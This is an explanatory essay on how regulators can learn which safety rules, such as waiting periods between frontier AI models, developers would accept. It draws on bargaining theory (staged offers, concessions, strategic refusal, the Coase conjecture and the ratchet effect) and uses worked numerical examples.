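# How regulators can learn which safety rules AI developers would accept: staged offers, concessions and strategic refusal

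## What do regulators need to know about AI developers, and why is asking not enough?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments, and sometimes groups of companies, write safety rules for this work, such as tests before release, outside audits, and limits on how soon one model may help build the next. Rule-writers have to decide how strict to make each rule, which depends partly on how much the companies will accept. The companies know a fair amount about this, but the rule-writers know little. Most of the theory on this problem comes from economists writing about polluting factories or buyers and sellers, so applying it to AI companies takes some inference.

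A rule that is too lenient leaves out safety measures that the developer would have accepted. But if the rule is too strict, the developer may refuse to sign, withdraw its product, sue, or fund a lobbying campaign, and the public may end up with less safety than a moderate rule would have brought.

A waiting period is a convenient example because it is measured in days. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law that would bar a new frontier model from helping to build a more capable successor for 60 to 90 days, as Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Anthropic meanwhile voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

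An imaginary company would accept a 40-day wait but would go to court over a 41-day one. Its *acceptance limit*, the strictest safety requirement it would accept rather than refuse, withdraw or fight, is 40 days. If the same requirement applied to its rivals, the company might accept 80 days, its *conditional limit*, because it would no longer fall behind them by waiting. Both limits depend on its *outside option*, what a party gets if there is no agreement. A company that can carry on under existing law, or move the work abroad, has a good outside option and so a low limit.

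Suppose a regulator proposes 90 days, the company refuses, and the regulator then proposes 60. The regulator is making *staged offers*, a series of proposed requirements, each revised based on the company's answer to the last. The drop from 90 to 60 is a *concession*, a move by either side towards the other's stated position. *Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself in advance, for instance through a statute that stops the regulator from going below 60 whatever the company answers.

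A developer's "true safety requirements" can mean what it would accept or what it would demand of others before joining. A regulator needs to know both. It can't safely treat Anthropic's 14 days as the company's acceptance limit, or the 60 to 90 days as its conditional limit. Anthropic chose the 14 days, so its limit is at least that long for as long as it keeps to them. The longer period is a public recommendation, and a company can recommend more or less than it would accept.

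A public statement can leave a developer's position unclear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Only the first reason would no longer apply if everyone paused together. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and guessed that he would not. Without his answer, a regulator cannot tell how much of his objection a wider agreement would remove.

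A regulator that doesn't know a developer's limit can lose half the waiting time it could have obtained. Suppose it thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 days. It can make one offer, and it gets no waiting at all if the developer refuses. An offer of x days succeeds with probability 1 − x/100, so it brings x(1 − x/100) days on average. This is largest at x = 50, where the regulator averages 25 days. If it had known the limit, it would have asked for exactly that and averaged 50. Half of the 25-day loss comes from developers that would have accepted more than 50 days, and the other half comes from developers with limits below 50, which refuse and don't wait at all.

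Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off for bargaining in general in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. A party that is unsure about its counterpart's values or outside option has to weigh the gain from demanding more against the risk of refusal, so some negotiations fail even when a deal acceptable to both sides exists. The paper is mainly about AI agents that bargain with one another, but the results it draws on concern buyers and sellers, and states close to war.

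### What a developer knows and a regulator does not

A developer's acceptance limit depends on at least three private facts: its compliance costs, the risks of its models, and how much delay it is willing to bear.

The main burden of complying with a waiting period is the work a company forgoes. A company whose engineers already rely on the newest model loses more in 60 days than one whose engineers don't, and outsiders can only guess how much more.

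Model risk is hard to see for the more basic reason that regulators cannot independently determine which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do, or how staff use them (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). Internal use includes building a successor model, the activity that a waiting period would govern. New York's RAISE Act helps a little by requiring large developers to register, but California's SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) adds that providers keep datasets, model weights and training procedures private, often as trade secrets, while the regulator has to prove any violation.

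A developer's willingness to bear delay is probably the hardest of all to observe. It depends on the company's cash, how close it thinks its rivals are, and what its investors will tolerate, and even an inspector with full access to its offices would not find it recorded in any file.

A company that tells a regulator "Sixty days is too long for us" might have unusually high costs, believe its model is harmless, or fear a competitor. The regulator needs to know the reason to choose a response, and the statement alone doesn't reveal it. If costs are high, the regulator might offer cheaper ways to comply. If the company claims the risk is low, it might ask for evidence, and if the company fears a competitor, it might try to bind that competitor to the same rule.

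The company may not know how long it needs either. Anthropic postponed the training of its next frontier model until January 2027 and, as The Straits Times reported, will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. It also said that the 14-day wait could grow. Even an honest estimate from a company in that position may be wrong. A regulator who later discovers the error will have trouble telling whether the company lied or made a mistake.

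Regulators in other fields partly avoid this problem by demanding records. Drug inspectors enter factories, and tax authorities inspect accounts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that this approach is hard to copy for AI because those powers rest on a settled policy about what firms must do, and governments have not settled whether or how to regulate AI. They need information to write the rules, but would normally rely on those rules to justify asking for it.

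### Why a plain answer is weak evidence

If the regulator just asks a company for its acceptance limit, the answer will be very close to what economists call *cheap talk*, a statement that the listener cannot verify and that does not directly harm the speaker if it is a lie. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where a speaker may withhold information but cannot lie, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. Some claims about a company's costs are further from cheap talk because they leave traces in its accounts.

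*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information cheap talk can convey. In its model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only the range that contains the truth.

The waiting period shows why. The limit can again be anywhere from 0 to 100 days. The regulator wants a rule exactly at the limit, the developer wants one ten days shorter, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the rule's distance from what it wants, as in the simple version that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches. The regulator can't rely on precise answers, because a developer with a limit of 60 would say 50 if the regulator believed the number it gave, and 40 if the regulator learned to add ten.

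The developer can still convey some information if it chooses between two answers. It says "short" if its limit is below 70 days and "long" if it is above, and the regulator sets the midpoint of that range, 35 or 85 days. A developer with a limit of exactly 70 would like 60, which is 25 days from either rule, so it has no reason to prefer one answer. Every other developer does better by answering truthfully. With a ten-day gap in interests, two answers are the most that can work, while a five-day gap allows three. Once the gap reaches 25 days, the answer conveys nothing, and the regulator sets 50 days whatever it hears.

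This is a favorable case for asking, since the developer wants a longer wait when its limit is higher. Many developers may just want the shortest wait. If one answer led to a shorter wait, those developers would all give it, and the regulator would learn nothing from their answers. Asking helps only to the extent that the developer shares the regulator's aim.

The usual expectation is that firms overstate their costs in order to soften a rule. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, studied a regulator that can see each firm's emissions but not its costs. They considered whether firms might tell the truth if nobody told them how their answers would affect their taxes. That was possible, they thought, but a strong tendency to exaggerate the cost of avoiding pollution was more likely. (Much of their paper concerns taxes that would make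 the truth pay.)

Some field evidence supports this. The law professor James Coleman compared what oil companies told the US Environmental Protection Agency about its renewable fuel rule with what they told investors in their annual filings, and summarised the results in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Two Audiences, Two Stories* (2015). Between 2010 and 2013, companies that opposed the rule listed on average about three ways it would harm them in each year's comments to the agency, but fewer than one in each year's filings. Some companies that had told the agency its requirements were infeasible assured investors that they were well placed to meet stricter ones.

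Coleman cautioned that companies may have exaggerated to the agency or played the danger down to investors. He also counted harms without measuring their size. Still, at least one of the two audiences was getting a slanted account, and companies risked less by misleading the agency, which cannot penalise them for exaggerating, than by misleading investors, who can sue.

thezvi makes a similar charge against Anthropic, that it wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another "for real". That is one critic's reading, with no measurement behind it like Coleman's.

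A developer may also overstate its willingness to accept rules because it wants the reputation. Amodei says that recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. If a strict position attracts staff, a company has a reason to sound stricter than it is.

A developer may also support a rule because it would burden rivals. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called the waiting-period plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation bent to serve the firms it covers. The French developer Mistral had complained in September that incumbents were pushing for rules that favoured them over competitors, according to IT之家's *美国AI巨头提议开发减速，欧洲同行和政界并不认同*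 (2026). The same report says the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw self-interest in a plan to slow down everyone behind the leaders.

These critics have interests too. Mistral competes with the companies it accuses, and an accusation of bad faith is as easy to make as a claim of good faith. None of the critics showed that any developer had claimed a limit higher than its real one.

Sacks made a sharper argument in September, which Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. He asked why these companies need a law when nothing stops them from slowing down by themselves. The conditional limit answers much of this argument, because a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone.

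*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and the specialists who adapt it. Suitable safety standards on both could leave all of them better off than no regulation, because the standards commit each side to efforts the other could not otherwise count on. A weak standard on the specialists alone could backfire. The model covers partners in a supply chain, so applying it to rival developers is a guess. It does show that a request for regulation need not be a trick. But an insincere company would make the same request as a sincere one, so the regulator cannot tell them apart by the request alone.

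A developer's actions are better evidence of its willingness to accept a rule than its public calls for regulation. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company calling for a slowdown had named a model it would delay. By the end of November Anthropic had named one, with a postponement of at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei that Common Dreams quoted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). How strongly this delay indicates willingness depends on what the company gave up, which is unclear. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company has many possible causes, but if investors didn't mind this delay, it reveals little about how the company would respond to one they opposed.

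If every developer understated the number of days it would accept by ten, the regulator could add ten to each answer. But if some understate and others overstate, an answer of "sixty days" may come from a company that would accept seventy or from one that would accept fifty, and no fixed correction works for both.

### Regulators and coalitions

How much an unreliable answer matters depends on who is asking. A regulator with legal authority can impose a rule even if the developer says no, though the developer can still sue, lobby or leave.

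The power can be clumsy to use. In 2026 the US congressman Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, and he wanted a purpose-made law instead, the Hungarian outlet Mandiner reported in *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). A regulator with only an awkward fallback has a poor outside option, and developers can take that into account when they answer.

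A coalition, whether of governments or of companies, needs the consent of each member. Suppose three developers have acceptance limits of 20, 60 and 90 days. A regulator could impose 60 days over the objection of only one developer, but a coalition of all three can agree on no more than 20. It could leave out the most reluctant developer and ask the other two for 60, but the company with the limit of 60 may accept less if a rival hasn't joined. So a coalition has to learn how each member's limit depends on who else joins. Conditional pledges, which are promises that bind only if stated others make them too, can help reveal this. A government that seeks voluntary signatures from developers has the same problem, whatever powers it holds elsewhere.

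The two settings also give developers different incentives. If a regulator will act anyway, a developer tries to influence the rule through what it says. A developer can hold out against a coalition, since the other members may lower the requirement to keep it in. In both settings, it may hide how strict a rule it could tolerate, for fear that revealing this will bring stricter demands later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In a coalition of companies, the members asking are also competitors who would profit from the answer.

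## What does a series of offers reveal about a developer that answers truthfully?

A truthful developer accepts every requirement up to its acceptance limit and refuses everything stricter. If it accepts a 25-day wait but refuses a 50-day wait, its limit is at least 25 days and below 50.

A regulator can find the limit quickly by always asking about the midpoint of the remaining range. Suppose it knows only that the limit is between 0 and 100 days, and it is dealing with the imaginary company whose limit is 40. The company refuses 50 days, accepts 25, accepts 37.5, refuses 43.75 and refuses 40.6. After these five answers, the regulator knows the limit is between 37.5 and 40.6 days, a range of about 3 days. Five more answers would narrow the range to a tenth of a day.

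If the regulator asks five questions and then sets the rule at the bottom of the remaining range, it secures an average of about 48 days of waiting, compared with 25 from the best single offer.

This only works if the regulator can keep asking after the company says yes. In many negotiations an acceptance settles the matter, so the regulator has to start with a strict rule and relax it, and each refusal adds delay.

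### Two developers and two rounds

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of developer, and the regulator can't tell which it faces. Permission to operate is worth, say, $40 million to either kind. Each unit of requirement, such as a day of waiting, costs the low-cost developer $0.4 million and the high-cost developer $1 million. The low-cost developer's limit is therefore 100 units, because 100 × $0.4 million equals the full value of permission, and the high-cost developer's limit is 40 units.

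A developer that refuses the regulator's first demand can't operate until the next round, when the regulator makes another. Both sides value the second round at 0.9 of the first. The regulator cares only about how many units the developer accepts and how soon.

Suppose the regulator first demands 90 units and lowers the demand to 40 if the developer refuses. If developers answer truthfully, a low-cost developer accepts the 90, while a high-cost developer refuses it and accepts the 40 a round later. On average the regulator gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 63 units. A single final demand of 100 would bring an average of only 50, because the high-cost developer would refuse it.

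| Regulator's demands | Average result with truthful developers |
| --- | --- |
| Each developer's exact limit, if the regulator knew it | 70 |
| 100, then 40 | 68 |
| 90, then 40 | 63 |
| 100 only | 50 |
| 50, then 40 | 43 |
| 40 only | 40 |

Opening at 90 leaves the low-cost developer a gain of 4 from its permission. Opening at 100 looks better, but the developer would then gain nothing and have no reason to take part.

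Opening at 50 would distinguish the two developers just as well as opening at 90, since only the low-cost one would accept. But the regulator would then be limited to 50 units from a developer that could bear 100.

The 63 also depends on the low-cost developer accepting 90 units when it could refuse and wait for 40.

### Bargaining over whole packages

Most safety rules have several clauses, so a developer's limit on one clause depends on what the others require. It might accept a long wait if the rule requires no outside audit, but only a short wait if it does.

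Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe a way to bargain over complete packages, the *monotonic concession protocol*. They had coined the name in 1994, as Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, notes. They designed it for software, such as programs that balance message traffic between rival telephone companies, so applying it to regulators is an extrapolation. It works as follows:

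1. Both sides propose a package at the same time.
2. In each later round, each side either repeats its proposal or makes one that the other side likes better. Neither can return to a tougher demand.
3. If one side's proposal is at least as good for the other side as the other side's own, they adopt it. If this is true in both directions, they toss a coin.
4. If both sides repeat themselves in the same round, the talks end without agreement.

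Designers of automated negotiators now usually have two parties take turns making offers instead, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025). This is closer to how a regulator and a company would negotiate.

These steps leave open who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested an answer decades earlier. Each side measures its gain from a package against having no agreement, and then works out what share of that gain it would lose by giving way:

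(gain from own package − gain from the other side's package) ÷ gain from own package

This share is also the highest chance of a breakdown that a side should risk by insisting on its own package. The side with the lower share concedes enough that the other side must concede next.

Suppose the regulator asks the low-cost developer for 90 units and the developer offers 20. The regulator would lose 70 of its 90 units, or 78%, if it accepted 20. The developer's gain would fall from 32 to 4, or by 88%, if it accepted 90. The regulator would lose the smaller share, so it concedes and lowers its demand to just under 80 units. The developer would now lose the smaller share by accepting, so it has to raise its offer.

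*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) explains that Zeuthen's rule leads to the package with the highest product of the two sides' gains. That is 50 units for the low-cost developer and 20 for the high-cost developer, half of each developer's limit. Even without any loss from delay, the regulator would average 35 units, compared with 63 from demanding 90 and then 40. Mutual concessions lead truthful parties to a compromise, and a regulator that mistook the compromise for the developer's limit would set its rules far too low.

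A truthful developer would accept any package it proposes, so the regulator learns of an acceptable package from each proposal. The clauses the developer gives up first are probably the ones it minds least.

Zeuthen's rule also requires each side to know how much the other gains from each package, which is what the regulator was trying to find out. A truthful developer could declare its costs at the start, but then the rounds would be unnecessary. Endriss describes a one-step version in which each side proposes one package and they adopt the one with the higher product of the two sides' gains.

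With a coalition, it also isn't obvious what counts as a concession to several parties at once. Endriss considers seven definitions. Under one of them, a new proposal only has to please one of the other parties, so a negotiator can alternate forever between a package that suits one developer and one that suits another. The other six guarantee that the talks end, but not that they end in agreement.

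### Revising a single draft

Parties that can't calculate each other's gains can work on a *single negotiating text*. A mediator writes one draft, the parties criticise it, and the mediator revises it until each of them prefers it to no agreement. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) takes its description of this method from a 1982 book by Howard Raiffa. *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* (Simmons) credits the method to Fisher, a negotiation scholar. President Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Egypt and Israel.

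The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea tried it with far more parties. According to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, the delegates asked three committee chairmen to write a single text in 1975, after six weeks of deadlock. The opening note of the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975) described the draft as a procedural device that did not represent any accepted compromise. Delegations could still propose any change, so they could discuss a clause without conceding it.

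Two years later the conference's president and the chairmen combined the parts into one document. According to the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10*, each chairman judged whether the talks justified changing his part, and clauses that nobody had negotiated stayed the same except for edits required by changes elsewhere. A revised clause was therefore some evidence of what delegations might accept, but it also depended on one chairman's judgment. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI later revised successive drafts in a similar way.

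Some of the disagreement at the conference was about facts. Delegations had contradictory figures for how many seabed mines each proposed limit on production would allow, and more rounds of offers would not have settled which were right. A small group of experts agreed on a common method of calculation and used it to compare what each proposal would allow over 20 years. An AI regulator might need something similar if it and a developer disagreed about how much a 60-day wait would slow research.

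The conference produced a convention in 1982, nine years after it began. The United States was content with most of it but rejected the part on seabed mining, so years of revision had not produced a text that every major party could accept.

### What packages reveal that single clauses miss

Suppose the high-cost developer has agreed to a 30-day wait. The wait costs it 30, and its permission is worth 40. The regulator would also like an outside audit, which would cost the developer 12. The regulator values the audit as much as 20 days of waiting.

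If the regulator and the developer change one clause at a time, they get stuck. The developer refuses to add the audit because that would bring its costs to 42. The regulator refuses to cut the wait to 14 days because it would lose 16 days and gain nothing in return.

But both would accept the two changes together. A 14-day wait with an audit lowers the burden on the developer from 30 to 26 and raises the value to the regulator from 30 to 34. When a truthful developer says it prefers this package, the regulator also learns that the audit is less of a burden to the developer than 16 days of waiting. The regulator can then vary the number of days to find out how much less, just as it searched for a single limit.

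Negotiators at the Law of the Sea talks faced this kind of trade-off over what mining companies should pay. A fixed charge on production would give the new seabed authority a predictable income from the start, but companies would have to pay it when they could least afford to. A share of profits would be due later, when they had the money. Offers that varied only the size of the fixed charge would not have shown how much the timing mattered. The chairman's draft combined both kinds of payment and left the figures for later.

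Klein and colleagues used computer simulations to measure how much value is lost when contracts are negotiated by changing one clause at a time. Two simulated parties voted on contracts with 100 optional clauses, and a mediator changed one clause per round, keeping the change only if both parties gained. The final contracts achieved on average 98% of the highest possible combined value when the clauses were independent, but only 87% when the value of each clause depended on which others were in the contract.

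The mediator did much better, reaching about 99%, after two changes to the procedure. It sometimes kept working from a draft that a party had rejected, and the parties marked each vote as strong or weak. A regulator could easily copy the second change by asking a developer how strongly it objects to each draft, but it would have to watch for exaggeration. A simulated party that called all its votes strong gained at the other's expense until the researchers limited how far either could get ahead in contested votes.

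### Problems that honesty doesn't solve

A rule with 50 clauses and two possible versions of each has about 10^15 combinations, as Klein and colleagues point out. Each yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of those remaining, so finding the developer's favorite could take 50 answers even if the regulator chose its questions perfectly. At one answer a month, that would take more than four years. A regulator would have to settle most clauses some other way and save its offers for the few that matter most.

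Honest answers can also be wrong. The lawyer who answers for a company may misjudge how long its engineers can wait. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. When each offer halves the range, an early mistake is serious because the regulator never returns to the half that contains the true limit. If the company with a 40-day limit mistakenly accepts 50 days and then answers correctly, the regulator concludes that its limit is between 50 and 53 days.

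The regulator could ask each question three times and take the majority answer. That raises the chance of five correct results to about 87%, but it takes up to 15 rounds. It also works only if the mistakes are independent, which they won't be if a company gets all three answers from the same faulty spreadsheet.

The developer may not know its own costs. It would have to predict how a long rule will affect work it hasn't done yet, and some clauses are expensive only in combination with others.

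*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar difficulty with AI agents that negotiated catering contracts. The agents had to judge what a contract was worth by working out how it would go in practice. They did well when conditions were predictable. In one setting with highly uncertain conditions, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. Companies have more time and expertise than these agents had, but they face larger unknowns.

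The agents rarely included clauses for changed conditions unless the researchers prompted them, although such clauses could have improved their contracts. A regulator could include them in its offers. For example, it might propose a 60-day wait that falls to 40 days if the measured delay to research exceeds an agreed amount. An honest developer that was unsure how much the wait would delay its research could accept this more easily than a fixed 60 days.

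A promise to review the rule later is a weaker version of the same idea. The Law of the Sea negotiators considered one for their temporary system of seabed mining. According to the United Nations memorandum, many delegations doubted that anyone could change the system once it was running, and they would not accept it just because it included a review clause.

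## Why would a developer refuse an offer it could accept?

In the two-round example, a low-cost developer gains $4 million if it accepts the opening demand of 90 units. If it refuses and the regulator lowers the demand to 40 units, the developer pays $16 million to comply and receives a permission worth $40 million, a gain of $24 million. Because this gain comes one round later, it is worth $21.6 million, more than five times the gain from accepting the opening demand. Refusing a requirement within one's acceptance limit in order to get a weaker one is called *strategic refusal*.

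If every low-cost developer did this, a regulator that announced "90, then 40" would get 40 units from everyone, but one round late. The delay would reduce their value to 36 units, compared with the average of 63 it would get from truthful developers. The regulator would have done better to demand 40 at the start.

A regulator that expected this would change its second demand. If everyone refuses 90, a refusal carries no information, so the developer is still equally likely to be of either kind. The regulator then does better to demand 100, which brings 50 units on average, than to demand 40. But a low-cost developer that expects a second demand of 100 gains nothing by waiting, so it should accept 90.

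### How often the low-cost developer refuses

Neither always accepting nor always refusing is stable, so the developer has to choose between them at random. How often it should refuse depends on what the regulator believes after a refusal.

If a refusing developer is low-cost with probability p, a second demand of 100 brings 100p units on average, because only a low-cost developer accepts it. A demand of 40 always brings 40, so the two are equal when p is 40%. If p were higher, the regulator would always demand 100, and low-cost developers would stop refusing. If p were lower, the regulator would always demand 40, and all low-cost developers would refuse. So p has to be exactly 40%.

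Suppose 30 developers have high costs and 30 have low costs. All 30 high-cost developers refuse 90 units because that is more than they can accept. For low-cost developers to make up 40% of the refusals, 20 of them have to refuse too. The other 10 accept, so a low-cost developer accepts with probability 1/3.

The developer will mix its answers like this only if accepting and refusing pay the same. Accepting is worth $4 million, and refusing is worth $21.6 million times the chance that the regulator softens, so that chance must be 4/21.6, or about 19%. After the other 81% of refusals, the regulator demands 100.

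The regulator gets 90 units from each of the 10 developers that accept, or 900 units. It gets an average of 40 units from each of the other 50, whichever second demand it makes, but the delay reduces this to 36, or 1,800 units from the group. The total is 2,700 units from 60 developers, an average of 45 each.

| Regulator's demands | Truthful developers | Strategic developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
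| 90, then 40, as announced in advance | 63 | 36 |
| 90, then whatever looks best | 63 | 45 |
| 100 only, binding | 50 | 50 |
| 46, then 40 | 41 | 41 |
| 40 only | 40 | 40 |

The regulator would also average 45 if it did nothing in the first round and demanded 100 in the second, so it would gain nothing by opening at 90. Opening just below 100 would raise the average to nearly 47, still less than the 50 it would average from a single demand of 100 that it could not soften.

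Bluffing harms honest developers. A high-cost developer can't accept 100 units, so it ends up without permission 81% of the time, and the regulator then gets no safety measures from it. If all developers were truthful, it would always reach an agreement.

Accepting 90 still proves that a developer is low-cost. Refusing it used to prove that the developer was high-cost, but now only lowers the chance that the developer is low-cost from 50% to 40%.

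In *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1983) analysed a game of this kind, with two parties, two periods and no ability to commit. Each answer gives the other side information that it then uses. They varied the cost of bargaining, the room for agreement and the length of the talks, and found that common beliefs about the effects were often unreliable. For example, a party can sometimes benefit from a higher cost of delay, as *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* recounts. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer in a hurry will concede more.

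### What happens when the regulator can always make another offer

The second demand of 100 worries a low-cost developer only because the talks end there. If the regulator can make a new demand after every refusal, and low-cost developers expect the demand to drop to 40 eventually, they will refuse 90 every time.

A low-cost developer that expects a demand of 40 units in the next round will accept at most 46 units now. Accepting 46 costs it $18.4 million and leaves $21.6 million, the same as it would get by waiting. The regulator does best by demanding 46 and then 40, for an average of 41 units. That average is 4 units lower than in the two-round game because the regulator is free to keep making offers.

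Faster offers make this worse, because the developer loses less by waiting for the next one. If each round were a tenth as long, the opening demand would fall to 40.6 units and the average to 40.1. The regulator would get hardly more from a developer that could bear 100 units than from one that could bear 40.

This is a version of the *Coase conjecture*, which the economist Ronald Coase proposed in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. As Kim explains it, the seller is tempted to cut the price over time to reach more buyers, so patient buyers wait, and the seller ends up charging the competitive price immediately. In this case, the regulator is the seller, the requirement is the price, and the low-cost developer is the buyer who would pay most.

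Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, proved the conjecture under stated conditions. They also noted that a monopolist facing many buyers is equivalent to a seller making repeated offers to one buyer whose valuation the seller doesn't know, so the result also applies to bargaining. In their simplest example, half the buyers value the good at 3 and half at 1, and each round of delay halves its value to everyone. The seller charges 2 and then lowers the price to 1, just as the regulator demands 46 and then lowers its demand to 40.

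The proof requires that buyers respond only to the current price, not to how the seller reached it. This always holds if even the least interested buyer values the good at more than it costs the seller, as in the example, where every developer would accept at least 40 units. It may not hold if some buyers value the good at almost nothing.

In that case the seller may be able to stay firm. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, showed that as the time between offers shrinks, the seller's profit can be anything from zero to the full profit of a monopolist that sets one price. Gul and colleagues describe how expectations can produce such different outcomes. Buyers keep buying at high prices as long as the seller charges what they expect. The seller does so because buyers would otherwise start to expect low prices and wait for them.

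A regulator that thinks some developers would refuse almost any waiting period might similarly rely on a reputation for firmness. But the theory allows the bad outcomes as well as the good ones, and Gul and colleagues saw no easy way to tell which would happen.

A regulator that needs six months of consultation before it can revise a proposal may also get better answers than one that can revise it overnight. This is by analogy with work by Charles Kahn, cited by Gul and colleagues, on a seller whose costs rise when it produces faster. Buyers know that such a seller can't flood the market, so it keeps some of its profit. A binding final offer would help more, if developers believed it. But Kim found that even a committed seller, if it chooses its price rationally, charges the competitive price unless the chance that it is committed is sufficiently high.

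### Why no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile agreement

So far only the developer has had private information. But the developer may also be unsure how much the regulator values a safety measure, and then both sides have a reason to bluff.

Suppose a regulator wants to pay a developer to run an extra safety test. The test could cost the developer anything from $0 to $100 million, and its benefit to the public could fall anywhere in the same range, with every amount equally likely. The developer knows only the cost, and the regulator knows only the benefit. Ideally, the developer would run the test whenever the benefit exceeded the cost.

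Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no voluntary procedure can achieve this without outside money. Their result covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including any series of offers. The proof can be this general because any procedure has an equivalent in which both sides confidentially report their figures to a coordinator, who then plays each side's strategy for it. If a side could do better by lying to the coordinator, its original strategy wasn't the best one. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to study procedures in which neither side can gain by lying.

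In the safety-test example, even the best procedure leads to a deal only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least $25 million. It misses 44% of the worthwhile tests, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16% of the total gain. An outsider would have to contribute at least $16.7 million per negotiation, on average, to make every worthwhile deal possible.

No procedure does better than a simple one in which both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the regulator's price is higher. When both sides act strategically, the developer asks for more than its cost and the regulator offers less than the test is worth to it. For example, a developer whose test would cost $30 million asks for $45 million, and a regulator that values the test at $50 million offers about $42 million. They fail to agree, although the test is worth $20 million more than it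 costs.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Either side can walk away if it expects to lose from taking part.
- The two figures are independent, and any amount within each side's range is possible.
- The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile.
- An extra dollar is worth the same to a party whatever else it has, and neither party minds risk.

Without these conditions, every worthwhile deal may be possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and they can make every worthwhile trade at a fixed price of 2. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) relaxed the assumption about the value of money and found that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

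The right to walk away matters most for AI rules. Earlier work that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss found efficient procedures that could leave a party worse off than with no deal. A regulator with legal authority might be able to impose such a procedure on a developer, but a coalition couldn't.

The theorem doesn't explain why the regulator fails to reach some agreements with the two developers. In that example, the regulator could get an agreement every time by demanding 40 units, but it loses some because it tries for more.

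### How an acceptance can be used against the developer

The example also assumes that an accepted demand is final. But regulators can usually tighten a rule later, which gives a developer another reason to refuse.

Suppose permission is worth $40 million a year for two years, and the developer pays the cost of the requirement each year. A low-cost developer that refuses in the first year expects the regulator to demand 40 units in the second, and accepting that demand would be worth $21.6 million to it. If accepting in the first year fixed the requirement for both years, the developer would accept up to about 71 units. But if the regulator can revise the requirement after a year, it will infer from the acceptance that the developer is low-cost and demand 100 units. The developer would then gain nothing in the second year, so it accepts no more than 46 units in the first. The regulator's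 freedom to revise the rule therefore lowers the first-year requirement the developer will accept by about 25 units.

This is the ratchet effect, which Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) studied in centrally planned economies in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. Planners revised a firm's incentives after seeing its output, so managers produced less than they could to avoid demanding targets later. In the paper's two-period model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and the planner can't commit in advance to the second period's terms. A highly productive firm sometimes hides its productivity and sometimes reveals it. To get the firm to reveal it, the planner may have to offer first-period terms that would be wasteful if there were no second period.

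The problem is worse when firms' efficiency can take any value in a continuous range. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) modelled a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project twice. The regulator sees the cost but not the firm's efficiency or effort. They proved that no first-period payment scheme can make every firm reveal its efficiency.

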